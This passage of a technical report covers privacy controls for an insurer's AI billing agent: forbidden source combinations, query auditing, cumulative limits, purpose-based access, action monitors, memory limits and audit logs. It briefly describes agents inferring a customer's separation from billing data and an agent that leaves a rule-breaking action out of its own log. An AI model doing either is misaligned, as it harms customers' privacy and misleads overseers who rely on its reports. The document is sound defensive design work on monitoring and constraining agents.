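### Forbidden combinations and the Chinese Wall

The most direct control is a list of sources that an agent may not combine. It is modelled on the Chinese Wall, the barrier used in finance to keep a consultant from using one client's secrets to advise a rival. David Brewer and Michael Nash formalised this barrier in 1989. They sorted companies into classes of competitors, such as banks and oil companies. A consultant may start with any bank, but once she has opened Bank A's files, she may not open any other bank's. She may still open the files of one oil company. Her permissions therefore depend on what she has already read.

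Brewer and Nash's second rule bars a consultant from writing to one company's file while she can read another company's confidential data. Suppose one consultant works for Bank A and an oil company, and another works for Bank B and the same oil company. Without this rule, the first could copy Bank A's secrets into the oil company's file, and the second could read them there.

For the billing agent, the insurer can replace rival companies with facts that should not be combined. Within one case, the agent might be allowed to learn about any two of a changed account, a changed address and a removed driver, but not the third. The insurer has to keep a separate access history for each case and customer. If it kept a single history for the agent, reading about one customer's move would limit what the agent could read about the next customer. The writing rule should cover case notes and memory,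 or the agent could save two facts in a note and read the third in its next run.

This rule would have prevented the agent from handling the late-payment dispute, which required all three facts. It is usually better to give the agent less detail. In this case, the agent needs to know that the car premium fell by £12 after a change the customer requested, but not what she changed. If the refund record shows only the amount and date, the agent can explain the bill without learning about the driver.

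Combinations that nobody has listed are harder to control. An agent that can read 30 fields has 435 possible pairs, 4,060 sets of three and 27,405 sets of four, and almost all of them are harmless. A rule about three named fields also won't prevent an agent from inferring a separation from other data, such as a new emergency contact or a second payment card. The insurer can reduce the work by first listing the conclusions it wants to exclude, then identifying the fields that would support each one. Qiao and colleagues built their test tasks in this order, from a sensitive conclusion back to its fragments. The resulting list will be incomplete, but it will contain the combinations that matter most to the people who wrote it.

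### Query auditing and refusals that reveal something

A more ambitious control, which database researchers call query auditing, would check each new answer against all the earlier ones. Before releasing a total, the system works out whether someone could combine it with the previous totals to calculate any individual's value, and refuses to release it if so.

Checking whether released totals reveal one person's value is practical for ordinary amounts. Each total is an equation, and a program can test whether the equations determine any single unknown. The check is much harder for yes-or-no facts, such as whether a customer has a long-term condition, because the program must also account for what the limit to two answers reveals. For example, if the total for three people is three, all of them have the condition. Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan showed in 2000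 that no efficient method exists for the general case, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. The number of possible combinations of answers can double with each person added, so 40 people can give more than a trillion.

An agent's sources don't even provide equations. The billing agent inferred the separation from common knowledge of how couples behave when they separate, and no database contains that knowledge. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) accepts the comparison with the inference problem in principle but notes that neither query auditing nor adding random noise to answers can be applied directly to agents that combine varied text.

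Auditing's second weakness, that a refusal can itself reveal information, does carry over. Suppose someone asks for the largest claim among Ann, Bea and Cora, gets the answer £9,000, and then asks for the largest claim between Ann and Bea. If that is also £9,000, the system can answer safely. If it is lower, the answer would show that Cora made the £9,000 claim, so the system refuses. But it refuses only in that case, so anyone who knows the rule can tell from the refusal that the claim was Cora's.

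*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) found a similar effect in simulated conversations between users and a support agent. Users without health insurance were 14 percentage points more likely than insured users to decline to discuss the subject. When a user declined, the model's next prediction shifted 33 points towards "not insured". For citizenship, the shift towards "not a citizen" was 30 points.

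The remedy in the auditing literature is to decide whether to refuse without looking at the protected answer. The insurer's rule should therefore always withhold the third field from the agent, whether or not the customer has changed anything. If the rule took effect only after all three changes, the billing team could infer from the message "combination blocked" that something had happened in the customer's life. A fixed rule also lets the agent disclose that its answer is incomplete. Tallam argues that partial results should not be presented as complete, and the agent can meet this requirement by showing a standard list of sources it never combines, which reveals nothing about a particular customer.

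### Cumulative limits

A running total is a cheaper substitute for a full audit. *PlanTwin* (2026), a design for agents that plan with a cloud-hosted model, gives each field a weight according to how much it helps to identify someone. For each object *o*, such as a customer's record, the system adds up what it has newly disclosed at every turn *t*:

*B*(*o*) = Σ Δₜ(*o*)

It blocks any disclosure that would raise *B*(*o*) above a set threshold. *PlanTwin* treats this as a practical rule and does not claim a full mathematical guarantee.

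The weights could reflect how far each fact narrows the group, measured in bits, where each bit halves the group. In the insurer's case, the changed account narrows 20,000 customers to 400, which is 5.6 bits. The move adds 3.7 bits and the removed driver 2.9, for a total of 12.3. A limit of 10 bits, which leaves a group of about 20 people, would allow the first two facts and block the third.

However, rarity is only a rough guide to sensitivity. A customer who changed her account, moved and switched to paperless bills might also be one of only four who did all three, yet that combination would not be sensitive. A single common fact, such as a monthly payment to a fertility clinic, may reveal far more. Weighting facts by rarity suits a report that leaves out names, where the danger is that someone recognises a customer. For a named customer, the insurer needs to weight each fact by what it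 suggests about her, which is a matter of judgement.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested a cumulative limit on live agents. The agents handled a calendar task in which each disclosure was allowed on its own, but the user had consented only to a limited total. Each agent ran 60 times under each of three conditions:

| Check on the agent | Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit | Gemma-4 exceeded the limit |
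|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 runs | 0 of 60 |
| Each action against the declared purpose | 20 of 60 runs | 0 of 60 |
| Running total against the consent limit | 0 of 60 runs | 0 of 60 |

Checking each action against the purpose made no measurable difference because every disclosure fitted the purpose. The cumulative check stopped every breach and blocked none of the 60 harmless runs or the 60 runs with a clean request. With only 60 runs in each group, the true rate of wrongly blocked runs could still be almost 5% in either group.

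The zero for the cumulative check is close to what its design guarantees, because the check counts the same quantity that defined a breach. Pandey and colleagues themselves read it as confirmation that the check works as intended. The result for Gemma-4 shows that some agents stay within such a limit unaided, at least on one task. The experiment also had a clear number to enforce, and an inferred separation has none. (Some breaches of purpose would escape even a perfect running total, because they become visible only when someone compares separate runs.)

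However, cumulative checks are uncommon. Pandey and colleagues compared the published designs of six guard mechanisms, without running them, and found that only two, Fides and SAFEFLOW, could keep the record that a cumulative consent limit requires. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, likewise finds that only a few mechanisms address inference over a whole session and that these are the least mature. It lists tracking a privacy budget across a session as an open problem.

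### Labels that record where a statement came from

A label can help control combinations of sources if it lists the sources instead of giving a single sensitivity level. Anything the agent writes after reading the three records would then have the label "payment account, address, policy change". A gateway could compare that list with the forbidden combinations before the text reaches a file or a recipient. The insurer can enforce the rule there and still let the agent read everything it needs for a dispute. After a mistake, the insurer can also use these labels to find every note that depended on a source the agent should not have used.

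Like sensitivity labels, these lists spread too far, so the gateway would also block the plain sentence "Your payment failed because the old account had closed." Tracking only the text that visibly comes from a source produces fewer false alarms but misses cases where a fact influences a choice, such as which policy to offer. Pandey and colleagues note that a system that also tracks this influence rejects nearly every disclosure after the agent has read something outside its purpose.

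One option is to draft the message to the customer again in a clean second run that receives only the fields the reply is allowed to depend on, here the failed payment and the fee. This run can't mention or act on a separation because it doesn't receive the address or the driver. The insurer pays for an extra run, and the reply can't use the other records even where they would legitimately help.

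### Separate agents for separate sources

The insurer could also divide the work permanently, with one agent for payments, one for contact details and one for policies. None of these agents would hold all three facts, but the agent or person who assembles the answer still would.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested how well divided agents resist a questioner who collects the pieces. In one scenario, separate agents hold customers' names, their purchases and their insurance claims. The questioner learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol kit but has no diagnosed heart condition, and concludes that he is worried about his heart. Across 119 invented scenarios, some with a sensitive goal and some with a harmless one, three kinds of defence gave these results:

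| Defence | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent considers the question by itself | 31–39% for two of three models | 64–76% |
| Each agent also estimates what the questioner already knows | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Agents share their histories and vote, and one objection blocks | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Dividing the sources did little until the agents considered what information the questioner might already have. Sharing histories let more harmless work continue than guessing what the questioner had. The researchers gave the questioner a correct plan in advance, so a real questioner would probably succeed less often. However, the billing agent's coordinator needs no plan, because its job is to collect the pieces of information.

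To judge whether a third fact would reveal too much, the agents need a shared history of the first two, but that history brings together much of the information the insurer kept apart. It could list only which fields each agent has released about a customer, without their values, which is enough to apply a rule about combinations. The specialist agents can also return conclusions instead of records. If the policy agent replies only that the refund was correct, the coordinator cannot infer a separation from the reply.

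### When the inference becomes a record

All these controls depend on when, if ever, they reset. A limit that resets with each session lets an agent with memory get two facts today and combine them with the third tomorrow. A limit that never resets eventually stops the agent from helping a customer who has had several disputes. Tying the count to the case is a workable compromise if the agent's working copies are deleted when the case closes, as the purpose statement requires within 30 days. If the copies are kept longer, the count should be kept for as long as they are.

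Kaneko and colleagues measured how an agent's memory affects what can be inferred about its users. They simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes from census data, who talked with a support agent across 80 sessions. The system kept summaries of earlier sessions in both conditions, but the agent could consult them in only one. By the later sessions, a model could correctly infer more of the users' attributes from the record when the agent had used its memory, and the gap generally grew. But the agent was less helpful without memory.

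The extra information came from ordinary conversation. In 38% of its replies, the agent with memory brought up a value from an earlier session, often taking it for granted. Users confirmed the value or didn't object, and the next summary recorded it. At the insurer, the agent might write, "Now that the policy is just for you, the fee will be lower." The customer cares about the fee and doesn't comment on the rest, so the next summary records that she lives alone. She then appears to have confirmed something the agent guessed from three billing entries. If the guess was wrong, she can correct it only by discussing her marriage with a billing agent.

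Telling the agent not to state or presuppose personal attributes reduced how much a model could infer to about the level without memory, and kept most of the gain in quality. Filtering what users said or anonymising the stored text lost much more of that gain. These results come mainly from simulated users, although a pilot with eight people found effects in the same direction.

Once an agent has written "recently separated" in the customer's file, the controls on combination no longer apply to that conclusion. The next agent that opens the file reads a single permitted record, so neither a forbidden-combination rule nor a running total detects the earlier combination. The insurer therefore has to check what agents write to files and memory at least as strictly as what they send out. It can reject conclusions that are not on the allowed list, keep the sources of accepted conclusions attached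 to them, and limit the purposes for which later tasks may read them.

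## Restricting access by purpose

Ordinary access rules cannot reserve a record for certain purposes. A role-based rule lets the billing agent read claims notes because billing agents need them. An attribute-based rule can depend on more facts, such as the time of day or the sensitivity of the record. But neither usually distinguishes reading a record to handle a dispute from reading it to make a retention offer.

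Purpose-based access control compares the purpose of a request with the purposes allowed for the data. It requires labels that list the allowed purposes and a reliable way to establish each request's purpose. Database researchers worked out how to label the data about twenty years ago. Establishing a request's purpose was difficult even with human users, and it is harder with agents, which choose their own steps and can attach any purpose to a query.

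An insurer may not need a new product to restrict access by purpose. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) compares the main families of access control and notes that an attribute-based policy can narrow access for each request if it is written to do so. Purpose can then be one of the attributes. *PuRBAC* adds purpose to role-based control. It describes a privacy rule in six parts: the type of data, the operation, the user, the purpose, any condition, and any obligation that follows the access, such as deleting a copy.

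### Purposes attached to data

In 2002, Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, then at IBM, argued in *Hippocratic Databases* that a database should be responsible for the privacy of the data it manages. They offered a rough design for others to improve. Each piece of data would carry a policy stating why it was collected, who could receive it and how long the owner could keep it, according to eWeek's *Data Security Oath*. The billing agent's purpose statement includes the same three items.

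Byun, Bertino and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, developed the idea into a model for ordinary databases made of tables. Purposes form a tree, with general purposes above specific ones. The insurer's tree might look like this:

- Any purpose
  - Service
    - Billing disputes
    - Claims handling
  - Marketing
    - Retention
    - New products

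Each data item has a list of allowed purposes, *A*, and a list of prohibited purposes, *P*. A request with purpose *a* passes if

*a* ∈ *A*↓ and *a* ∉ *P*↕.

Here *A*↓ means the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree. *P*↕ means the prohibited purposes and everything below or above them. It includes the purposes above because a general purpose includes the specific ones beneath it. If a customer has refused emails about new products, a request for her address for "marketing" has to fail, since marketing could include those emails.

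Prohibitions override permissions. Suppose a policy allows access to claims notes for "service" and prohibits it for "marketing". At first the prohibition has no added effect, because marketing is not on the allowed list. If a manager later adds "retention", a type of marketing, to that list, the prohibition still blocks retention requests until someone removes it.

The insurer can attach these lists of allowed purposes to a whole table, a column, a row or a single cell. One list per column is enough for most fields, because every entry in the column has the same allowed purposes, as with handlers' notes. A customer's own choices, such as refusing certain emails, need lists on individual cells.

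### One query, two purposes

Suppose the billing agent asks for five fields about the physiotherapy customer, member 88213047. Under these labels, the answer depends on the purpose:

| Field | Allowed | Prohibited | For billing disputes | For retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Any purpose | None | Returned | Returned |
| Email address | Any purpose | New products | Returned | Returned |
| Amount charged | Service | None | Returned | Hidden |
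| Treatment code | Service | Marketing | Returned | Hidden |
| Handler's note | Service | Marketing | Returned | Hidden |

The database enforces this by rewriting the query before running it. One method adds the compliance test as a condition for every requested field, so a record is dropped if any of its fields fails. The retention query would then return nothing. Another method tests each cell and blanks only those that fail, so the same query returns the customer's name and email address. Blanking preserves more of the answer, but the agent may take an empty note to mean no note exists and tell the customer so. Replacing the blank with a marker such as "withheld for this purpose" avoids that mistake.

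The rewriting also has to cover the fields that a query uses to select records. If a sales manager's query returns only the names of customers whose treatment code indicates a long-term condition, the output contains no medical column but still reveals that everyone listed has such a condition.

The test takes little time to run. A program can give each purpose one bit and expand the lists in advance, so each check is a quick comparison of numbers. In early experiments, checks on individual cells added little overhead and worked on large databases. Zhu and Wang timed a similar check in a gateway for agents, on one machine and with no language model involved. The median request took 0.25 milliseconds with the added check and 0.17 without it.

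Passing the purpose test doesn't guarantee data minimisation. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Share No More Than the Request Requires*, observe that a policy engine returns whatever a requester may see, even if the request needs less. They sketch a protocol for selecting the smallest sufficient set of records but report no tests of it. The insurer can partly limit the excess by adding conditions. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* adds a third category, between allowed and prohibited, for purposes that are acceptable under stated conditions. For example, the agent could open a handler's note for a billing dispute only if the note belongs to the disputed claim.

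### Establishing what a request is for

The compliance test treats the purpose of the request as given, so everything depends on where that purpose comes from. The insurer has four main options:

| Source of the purpose | How it works for the billing agent | Reopening the note after the dispute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The agent writes a purpose on each query | Passes if the agent writes "billing disputes" | The agent can be wrong or misled |
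| Role or workflow | The case system supplies the purpose while the case is open | Refused | One workflow can serve several purposes |
| User's request | A model turns the customer's complaint into limits | Refused if the limits expire with the dispute | The model can misread the request, or the request can be improper |
| Short-lived token | The agent presents a token containing the purpose, case number and expiry time | Refused after expiry | The purpose in the token may be wrong |

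A declared purpose is the easiest evidence of purpose to collect and the least reliable. A clerk who types a false purpose usually knows it is false, but an agent may write "billing disputes" because its previous 50 queries had that label. Declarations are still worth keeping because a reviewer can compare them with the rest of the log, but they should not grant access to sensitive fields.

The workflow is a better source for the purpose because the agent doesn't control it. Some early designs inferred the purpose from the application that sent the query, and the conditional model checks it against attributes of the user and the context. At the insurer, the case system can start the agent with a case number and the purpose "billing disputes", then withdraw both when the case closes. This would block the second read of the claims notes, but not misuse that began while the dispute was still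 open.

A request gives more detail than a workflow. For example, "I paid twice for physiotherapy on 12 March" points to one customer, one provider and one date. Turning a request into access limits requires interpretation, and three of the four recent designs described below use a language model for this.

A token carries the purpose from the system where the insurer establishes it to the database where it is needed. Many services use the OAuth standard to let one program act on a user's data in another. Ordinary OAuth tokens carry broad scopes, such as "read claims". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests, published in 2023, lets a program request particular actions on particular data in a structured form. The extension's common fields don't include purpose, but the insurer can define its own request type with fields for purpose and case number. Under a draft standard, transaction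 tokens would carry such details unchanged through a chain of internal services. Other drafts let a token name both the agent and the person it acts for. That would fix the problem of borrowed logins, but it wouldn't establish what a particular read is for.

Short token lifetimes matter more for agents than for staff. If a token lasts all day, the agent can still cite a dispute as its purpose six hours after settling it. Zhu and Wang recommend ending the agent's authority after a set time, a set number of turns or the completion of the task, whichever comes first. For the billing agent, task completion is the most useful limit if the case system records it promptly.

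### Limits derived from a request

In Conseca, a language model writes limits for each request and an ordinary program enforces them. These limits can be specific. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, a user named Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. The generated policy forbids deletion and allows the agent to send email only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. If the agent proposes an action the policy does not allow, the program refuses and returns the reason. The agent can then try a different action, but it gives up after repeated failures.

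The last condition in the example is also a weak limit, because the agent writes the subject line and can type "urgent" on any email. The insurer would have the same problem with a rule that allowed a read whenever the agent gave a reason containing the word "dispute". A limit should depend on facts from the case system that the agent cannot change, such as the claim number.

Conseca checks each action separately, so it cannot replace a cumulative limit. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that sending one email may be harmless while flooding an inbox is not, and they leave limits on sequences of actions to future work. Writing the policy can also take seconds for each task, although an organisation could store policies for common requests.

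Zhu and Wang, of the company Accentrust, propose a more formal version. A gateway reads the user's request and issues a short-lived certificate recording what the request justifies. The certificate lists permitted types of action, such as reading or exporting, and sets limits on records, dates and amounts. It also identifies the user and application so that another agent can't reuse it. The gateway derives the certificate only from the user's authenticated message, so attachments, search results and the agent's memory cannot add to it.

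The certificate works in two ways. The gateway hides any tool that the request doesn't justify, so an agent asked to summarise records never sees the export tool. The gateway then checks the contents of every call to the remaining tools. Throughout, the certificate can only narrow what the ordinary access rules allow:

*allowed for this request* ⊆ *allowed for this application*.

This guarantee limits the damage when a model misreads a request. Suppose the customer writes that she has paid twice and is thinking of leaving, and the model infers that she wants a better offer. If the insurer's fixed rules do not let the billing agent make offers, the certificate cannot add that permission. But the guarantee does not ensure that the certificate is narrow enough, because a certificate that permits everything the agent may ordinarily do also satisfies it.

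Zhu and Wang tested enforcement separately from interpretation. In 176 artificial tasks with certificates they wrote themselves, the gateway exposed no unjustified high-risk tools and accepted no inconsistent actions. In another 306 trials, three open-weight models wrote the certificates and planned the work. Of these trials, 198 involved an attack or an ambiguous request. The gateway accepted 40 actions that the request did not justify. All 40 ended as drafts awaiting approval, and none took effect.

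In the 176-task test, the underlying system completed no unsafe actions even without certificates, because it already held risky changes as drafts. The absence of completed harm is therefore weaker evidence for the certificates than it appears. Drafts also do little to prevent the billing agent's misuse. A manager can reject a draft before it changes anything, but a read discloses the note before anyone can review it.

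In a separate set of 55 tasks per model, the models correctly identified the type of action, such as reading, in 73% to 85% of cases, but correctly identified which records the request covered in only 18% to 58%. In 24 of the 40 failures, an action exceeded the requested amount and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop it. For an insurer, these results favour taking the customer number, claim number and dates from the case system and using the model only for what the case system cannot supply.

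The system performed poorly on legitimate work. Of 108 legitimate trials, it completed none without review and produced a usable draft in 36. In 67 others the model wrote a malformed call, so much of the poor performance was due to model errors. When Zhu and Wang recalculated the results with stricter limits, the unjustified drafts fell to zero, but the share of legitimate trials with a usable draft fell from 33% to 14%.

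The models were GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models would probably write better certificates and fewer malformed calls. The prototype also needs work before an insurer could rely on it. It keeps its certificates in temporary memory, and Zhu and Wang say production use would require, among other things, permanent storage, tamper-proof logs and protection against reuse across several servers.

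### Checking what the agent sends

Access rules and certificates mostly act before the agent has the data. An agent that has properly opened a note may still use its contents for another purpose. Dong and colleagues designed a monitor for this stage that inspects each tool call after the model writes it and before the tool runs. Without the monitor, their models broke an explicit restriction in 40 of 90 calls.

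The monitor's rule has five inputs: the source *s*, the data item *d*, the purpose *p*, the recipient *r* and the field *f* in which the item appears. A call breaks the rule if the agent's context contains *d*, the model has put *d* into *f*, and the policy does not allow the combination (*s*, *d*, *p*, *r*, *f*). The task supplies the purpose, the tool's registration fixes the recipient, and each protected item carries a record of its source and permitted uses. The monitor takes none of the policy from the model, so an agent can't make a disclosure acceptable by claiming that an audit requires it.

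The simplest setting blocks any call that breaks the rule. The monitor can also remove or transform the item, or ask a person to confirm the call. A confirmation applies only to the exact call the person saw, so the agent needs a new one if it later changes any value.

The monitor can also recognise some derived values. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a known formula converts an income of $175,000 into the product tier "premium". If the policy allows this conversion for financing but not for marketing, the monitor blocks a marketing call that contains "premium", even though the call does not include the income itself. The insurer could similarly register the flag "long-term condition: yes" as derived from treatment codes.

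This would catch an agent that copied the flag into a marketing tool, but not the retention offer, which combines a lower premium with extra physiotherapy in the agent's own words. The monitor detects exact values and registered conversions but misses paraphrases and conclusions the model reaches by itself.

Its test was also very limited. Dong and colleagues replayed prepared calls from 12 invented sessions. The monitor blocked all 12 calls that copied a protected profile. In a second set, it blocked nine prohibited calls and passed three authorised ones. These results confirm that the monitor applies its rules, but the test didn't include a live model trying to complete a task. Every protected item also had a complete record of its source, which few organisations have for their existing data.

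Protected data can also affect a choice without appearing in a call. To test for this, Dong and colleagues changed only the customer's income between otherwise identical prompts and forbade the models to use it. Two DeepSeek models chose the "standard" product in all 60 calls. When the policy allowed income to determine the product, the same models followed the rule in all 30 calls, so they were able to use it. This is reassuring, but it covers only two models and one field. An insurer could use the same method by running the same dispute with and without a long-term condition in the notes and comparing the replies. It would have to repeat each version several times, because the models' wording varied even when the income stayed the same.

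### Limiting what the agent keeps

An agent cannot reuse information, such as a diagnosis, that it no longer has. *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the difference between information that an agent needs as evidence and information that it may keep. If a user asks whether she has a meeting reminder, the agent may have to read a notification containing a name, a place and a phone number, but the answer is only yes or no. Agents often carry those details forward in summaries, memory and messages to other agents.

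Purpose IR turns the user's request into a small program, represented as a graph. A language model reads only the request and proposes what information the task needs. An ordinary program then builds and checks the graph, which has three kinds of step. Evidence steps look up facts, such as whether something exists, how many there are or what a value is. Intermediate steps combine those results and cannot access the original records. Output steps define what the agent may keep. The system rebuilds the agent's stored information from the outputs alone. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, it withholds the result.

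For the physiotherapy dispute, the evidence would be the handler's note and the permitted output would be "two separate appointments: yes". The agent could answer the customer without keeping the complications or prognosis in memory. If she later mentioned leaving, the agent would have to open the note again, which a purpose rule tied to the open case could block. Both controls are needed because a purpose rule can't remove a note from the agent's memory, and limiting memory doesn't stop the agent from reading the note again. Neither control helps if the customer mentions leaving while the agent still has the note open.

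Chen and colleagues compared Purpose IR with other methods on 1,200 cases from three systems for running agents. A case counted as private if the stored result contained nothing unauthorised, and as successful if it contained what the task needed:

| Method | Private | Successful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.7% | 80.5% | 23.9% |
| Presidio | 26.0% | 71.0% | 20.8% |
| Fides | 99.1% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
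| Purpose IR | 99.6% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Presidio, which detects names and numbers and performed poorly in RECONS's tests, gave barely more privacy than no protection. Fides, which tracks where information came from and restricts its flow, was almost as private as Purpose IR but lost much more of the useful information. When Chen and colleagues let Purpose IR keep more than its declared outputs, privacy fell to 34.9%. Most of the protection therefore came from rebuilding the stored information rather than from interpreting the request.

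Purpose IR produced an action that was both safe and helpful in 77.3% of 493 cases from PrivacyLens, an outside benchmark of privacy-sensitive actions. The next-best method did so in 66.9%. A language model judged these results. Purpose IR's privacy rate was 86.6%, well below its near-perfect rate in the main test, so that rate may not hold for other kinds of task.

Interpretation is again the weaker part. On 300 requests that required several linked steps, the system built the intended program for 194 with a small model (0.8 billion parameters) and for 288 with a larger one (27 billion). Privacy was perfect with both models, so the mistakes made the results less useful but did not release any extra data.

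The formal guarantee covers only the program the system builds. If the billing supervisor asks for a churn list, Purpose IR could produce one with no unnecessary details, because that was her purpose. The insurer therefore has to compare her request with the agent's purpose statement before any of these systems interprets it. The design also suits answers with a defined form, such as a date, a count or an error code. An explanation of an unusual charge is harder to fit into a fixed output, so the insurer would have to define its own short list of reasons.

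### How purpose rules fail

A vague purpose can pass the compliance test. If the agent labels its request "service", which can describe almost anything, it can read the handler's note because "service" is on the allowed list. The insurer can instead accept only purposes at the bottom of the tree, such as billing disputes or claims handling. This won't stop the agent from giving a false label, but it makes one easier to recognise. For example, "billing disputes" is false if the customer has no dispute.

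Purposes also widen when refusals cause complaints. Suppose the sales team complains that the agent can't see payment histories when it talks to customers who may leave. Someone could add "retention" to the allowed list for that field, which would at least be visible. Moving "retention" from "marketing" to "service" in the tree would be quicker, and they could argue that keeping a customer is a service to her. But that edit would open every field that allows "service", including the claims notes, and the prohibition on "marketing" would no longer cover retention. Before anyone changes the tree, the insurer should therefore list every field the change would open, and the head of billing should approve the list.

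Old data rarely has labels. The insurer must then choose between refusing access to unlabelled fields, which may stop legitimate work on the first day, and allowing it, which leaves most of the data unprotected. Copies can also lose their labels. If a reporting database contains last night's claims notes without them, an agent with access to that database can bypass the rule unintentionally. Free text is difficult even with a label. One handler's note may contain a date that the agent needs, a diagnosis that it doesn't and a comment about the customer's family, and a label on the column applies to all three. Handlers may also have typed medical details into the billing comments, which nobody thought to prohibit for marketing use.

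Strict rules can make an agent less useful, though how much varies widely. Agents completed two fewer tasks out of 20 with Conseca. Zhu and Wang's system completed no legitimate task without review, while agents did slightly better with Purpose IR than with no protection. Systems that depend more on a model's guess about which records a request covers seem to lose more legitimate work, but the tests differ too much to establish this. Asking a person to approve each doubtful case is a poor way to recover the loss. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that frequent confirmations tire users and lead them to grant too much. Zhu and Wang add that an attacker could exhaust reviewers with plausible drafts.

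Access rules are much less effective once the agent has the data. Khanzadeh and colleagues distinguish what their protocol could guarantee when data is released from the risks that follow. Those risks include further inference from the data and the lack of any reliable way to make a language-model system return what it has received. Their design would reduce the exposure by first releasing a written answer that cites its sources, and releasing the underlying documents only if the owner approves. The insurer could reduce exposure in a similar way with a service that gives the billing agent conclusions instead of claims notes.

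### Where to begin

Labelling everything before enforcing anything would take years in a company with thousands of database columns. The billing agent uses only a small share of them, and an even smaller share contains medical information. The insurer can protect those fields first:

1. **Label the medical fields.** These are the handlers' notes, diagnoses and treatment codes, including any copies that the agent can reach. The labels should allow service and explicitly prohibit marketing. If the agent doesn't need a copy, removing its access is simpler than labelling the copy.
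2. **Take the purpose from the case system.** The agent should have its own account and receive a token for each case, with the customer number, the claim number and an expiry tied to closure. The agent's own declarations go into the log but grant nothing.
3. **Record refusals before enforcing them.** Zhu and Wang's design includes a shadow mode for this, in which the gateway logs what it would have decided. Suppose the rules would have refused 40 reads in 1,000 disputes, and 35 of these happened because staff closed cases before the agent had sent its reply. The insurer should then change when cases close and leave the purposes as they are.
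4. **Enforce the rules on the medical fields.** Unlabelled fields can keep their existing permissions for now, but someone should own the list of them and a date for reducing it.
5. **Check the tools that send or store information.** Messages to customers, notes in customer files and the agent's memory come first, because a medical detail that reaches any of them can outlast the dispute. Fixed output fields are more reliable here than a search for forbidden words.
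6. **Extend the labels to payment and contact records.** These cause less harm individually, but the agent can combine them, so the insurer should start with the fields on its list of forbidden combinations.

Limits that a model derives from each request can wait until these rules work. They are the least reliable part of the recent designs, and the billing agent has little need for them because nearly all its requests have the same purpose. They are more useful for a general office assistant, whose purpose changes with every request and can't be looked up in a case system.

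## Reviewing logged accesses against the task

A purpose rule tied to an open case still allows any improper read that the billing agent makes before the case closes. To find such reads, a reviewer has to work out from the log why the agent opened each record, but few logs are designed to record that. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* gives examples of what a standard health audit trail can show: which records a user opened, which users opened a given record, and which logins failed. None of these examples includes the reason a user opened a record.

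### What a log entry needs

When an agent works under a user's login, the log may not show which of them acted. A login token that names both can prevent this. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that in the common JSON Web Token format, an "actor" field can identify whoever is acting on the user's behalf. In cloud permission systems, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the service that receives a call may get the agent's identity but no information about which task justifies the call or how much authority the user delegated.

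The table shows the billing agent's second read of the physiotherapy customer's note, as an ordinary database might log it and with the details a reviewer needs:

| Field | Ordinary entry | Fuller entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:47 | 10:47 |
| Agent | Shared account "billing" | Billing agent, run 5127 |
| Delegating user | Missing | Billing clerk 0417 |
| Task | Missing | Dispute 20931, settled at 10:42 |
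| Purpose label | Missing | Billing disputes (set by the case system) |
| Record and fields | Claims notes, member 88213047 | Handler's note on claim 7714, full text |
| Tool arguments | Missing | Member 88213047, claim 7714, all notes |
| Destination | Missing | Draft email to the customer, 10:49 |
| Parent agent | Missing | None |

The ordinary entry shows a reviewer only that billing software opened a customer's notes during working hours. The fuller entry shows that the agent reopened the note five minutes after settling the dispute and then wrote the customer another email. The customer may simply have asked a second question about the charge, but the reviewer now has a reason to read the email.

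When one agent passes work to another, a reviewer also needs to know which agent passed it on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log record for these requests, with identifiers for the calling agent, the task, the task that led to it and the whole workflow. A reviewer could use these to trace a read by a letter-writing agent back to the billing dispute, but the insurer would have to add fields for the purpose and the data touched, which the sample lacks.

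The insurer needs a record of accesses that the agent doesn't write, such as the database's own log or the log of a gateway that every call must pass through. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) compares an agent that behaved properly with one that broke a rule and left the action out of its log. The two logs can be identical, so no check that reads only the agent's log can distinguish the two cases. If the agent's log lists three reads for a dispute and the database's log lists four, the reviewer should start with the read missing from the agent's log. The insurer also needs a separate record of approvals, including the exact arguments the person approved, because a database log shows only what ran.

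*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. The logged reasoning may be the best available clue to why the agent opened a note, but it often repeats the sensitive details. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests giving each type of reader a different view of the log. An auditor would see policy versions and the scope of the agent's credentials. An affected customer would see only the action that involved her, the claimed basis for it, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy. The insurer's reviewer could likewise start with field names and case times, and open the note only if these leave doubt.

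### How hospitals explain an access

Hospitals have long kept access logs that don't record the reason for each access, but researchers have found a way to recover many of these reasons from other records. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) observed in *Explanation-Based Auditing* that a legitimate access usually leaves a trace of its reason elsewhere in the database. For example, if Dr Dave opened Alice's record and the appointments table shows that she was due to see him, the appointment explains the access.

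They call a reusable pattern of this kind an explanation template. It is a database query that follows a path from the patient in a log entry, through other tables, back to the user in the same entry:

*log.patient* = *appointment.patient* and *appointment.doctor* = *log.user*

Both conditions are necessary. An appointment with a different doctor doesn't explain why Dave opened the record unless another table connects the two doctors, for example by showing that they work in the same department.

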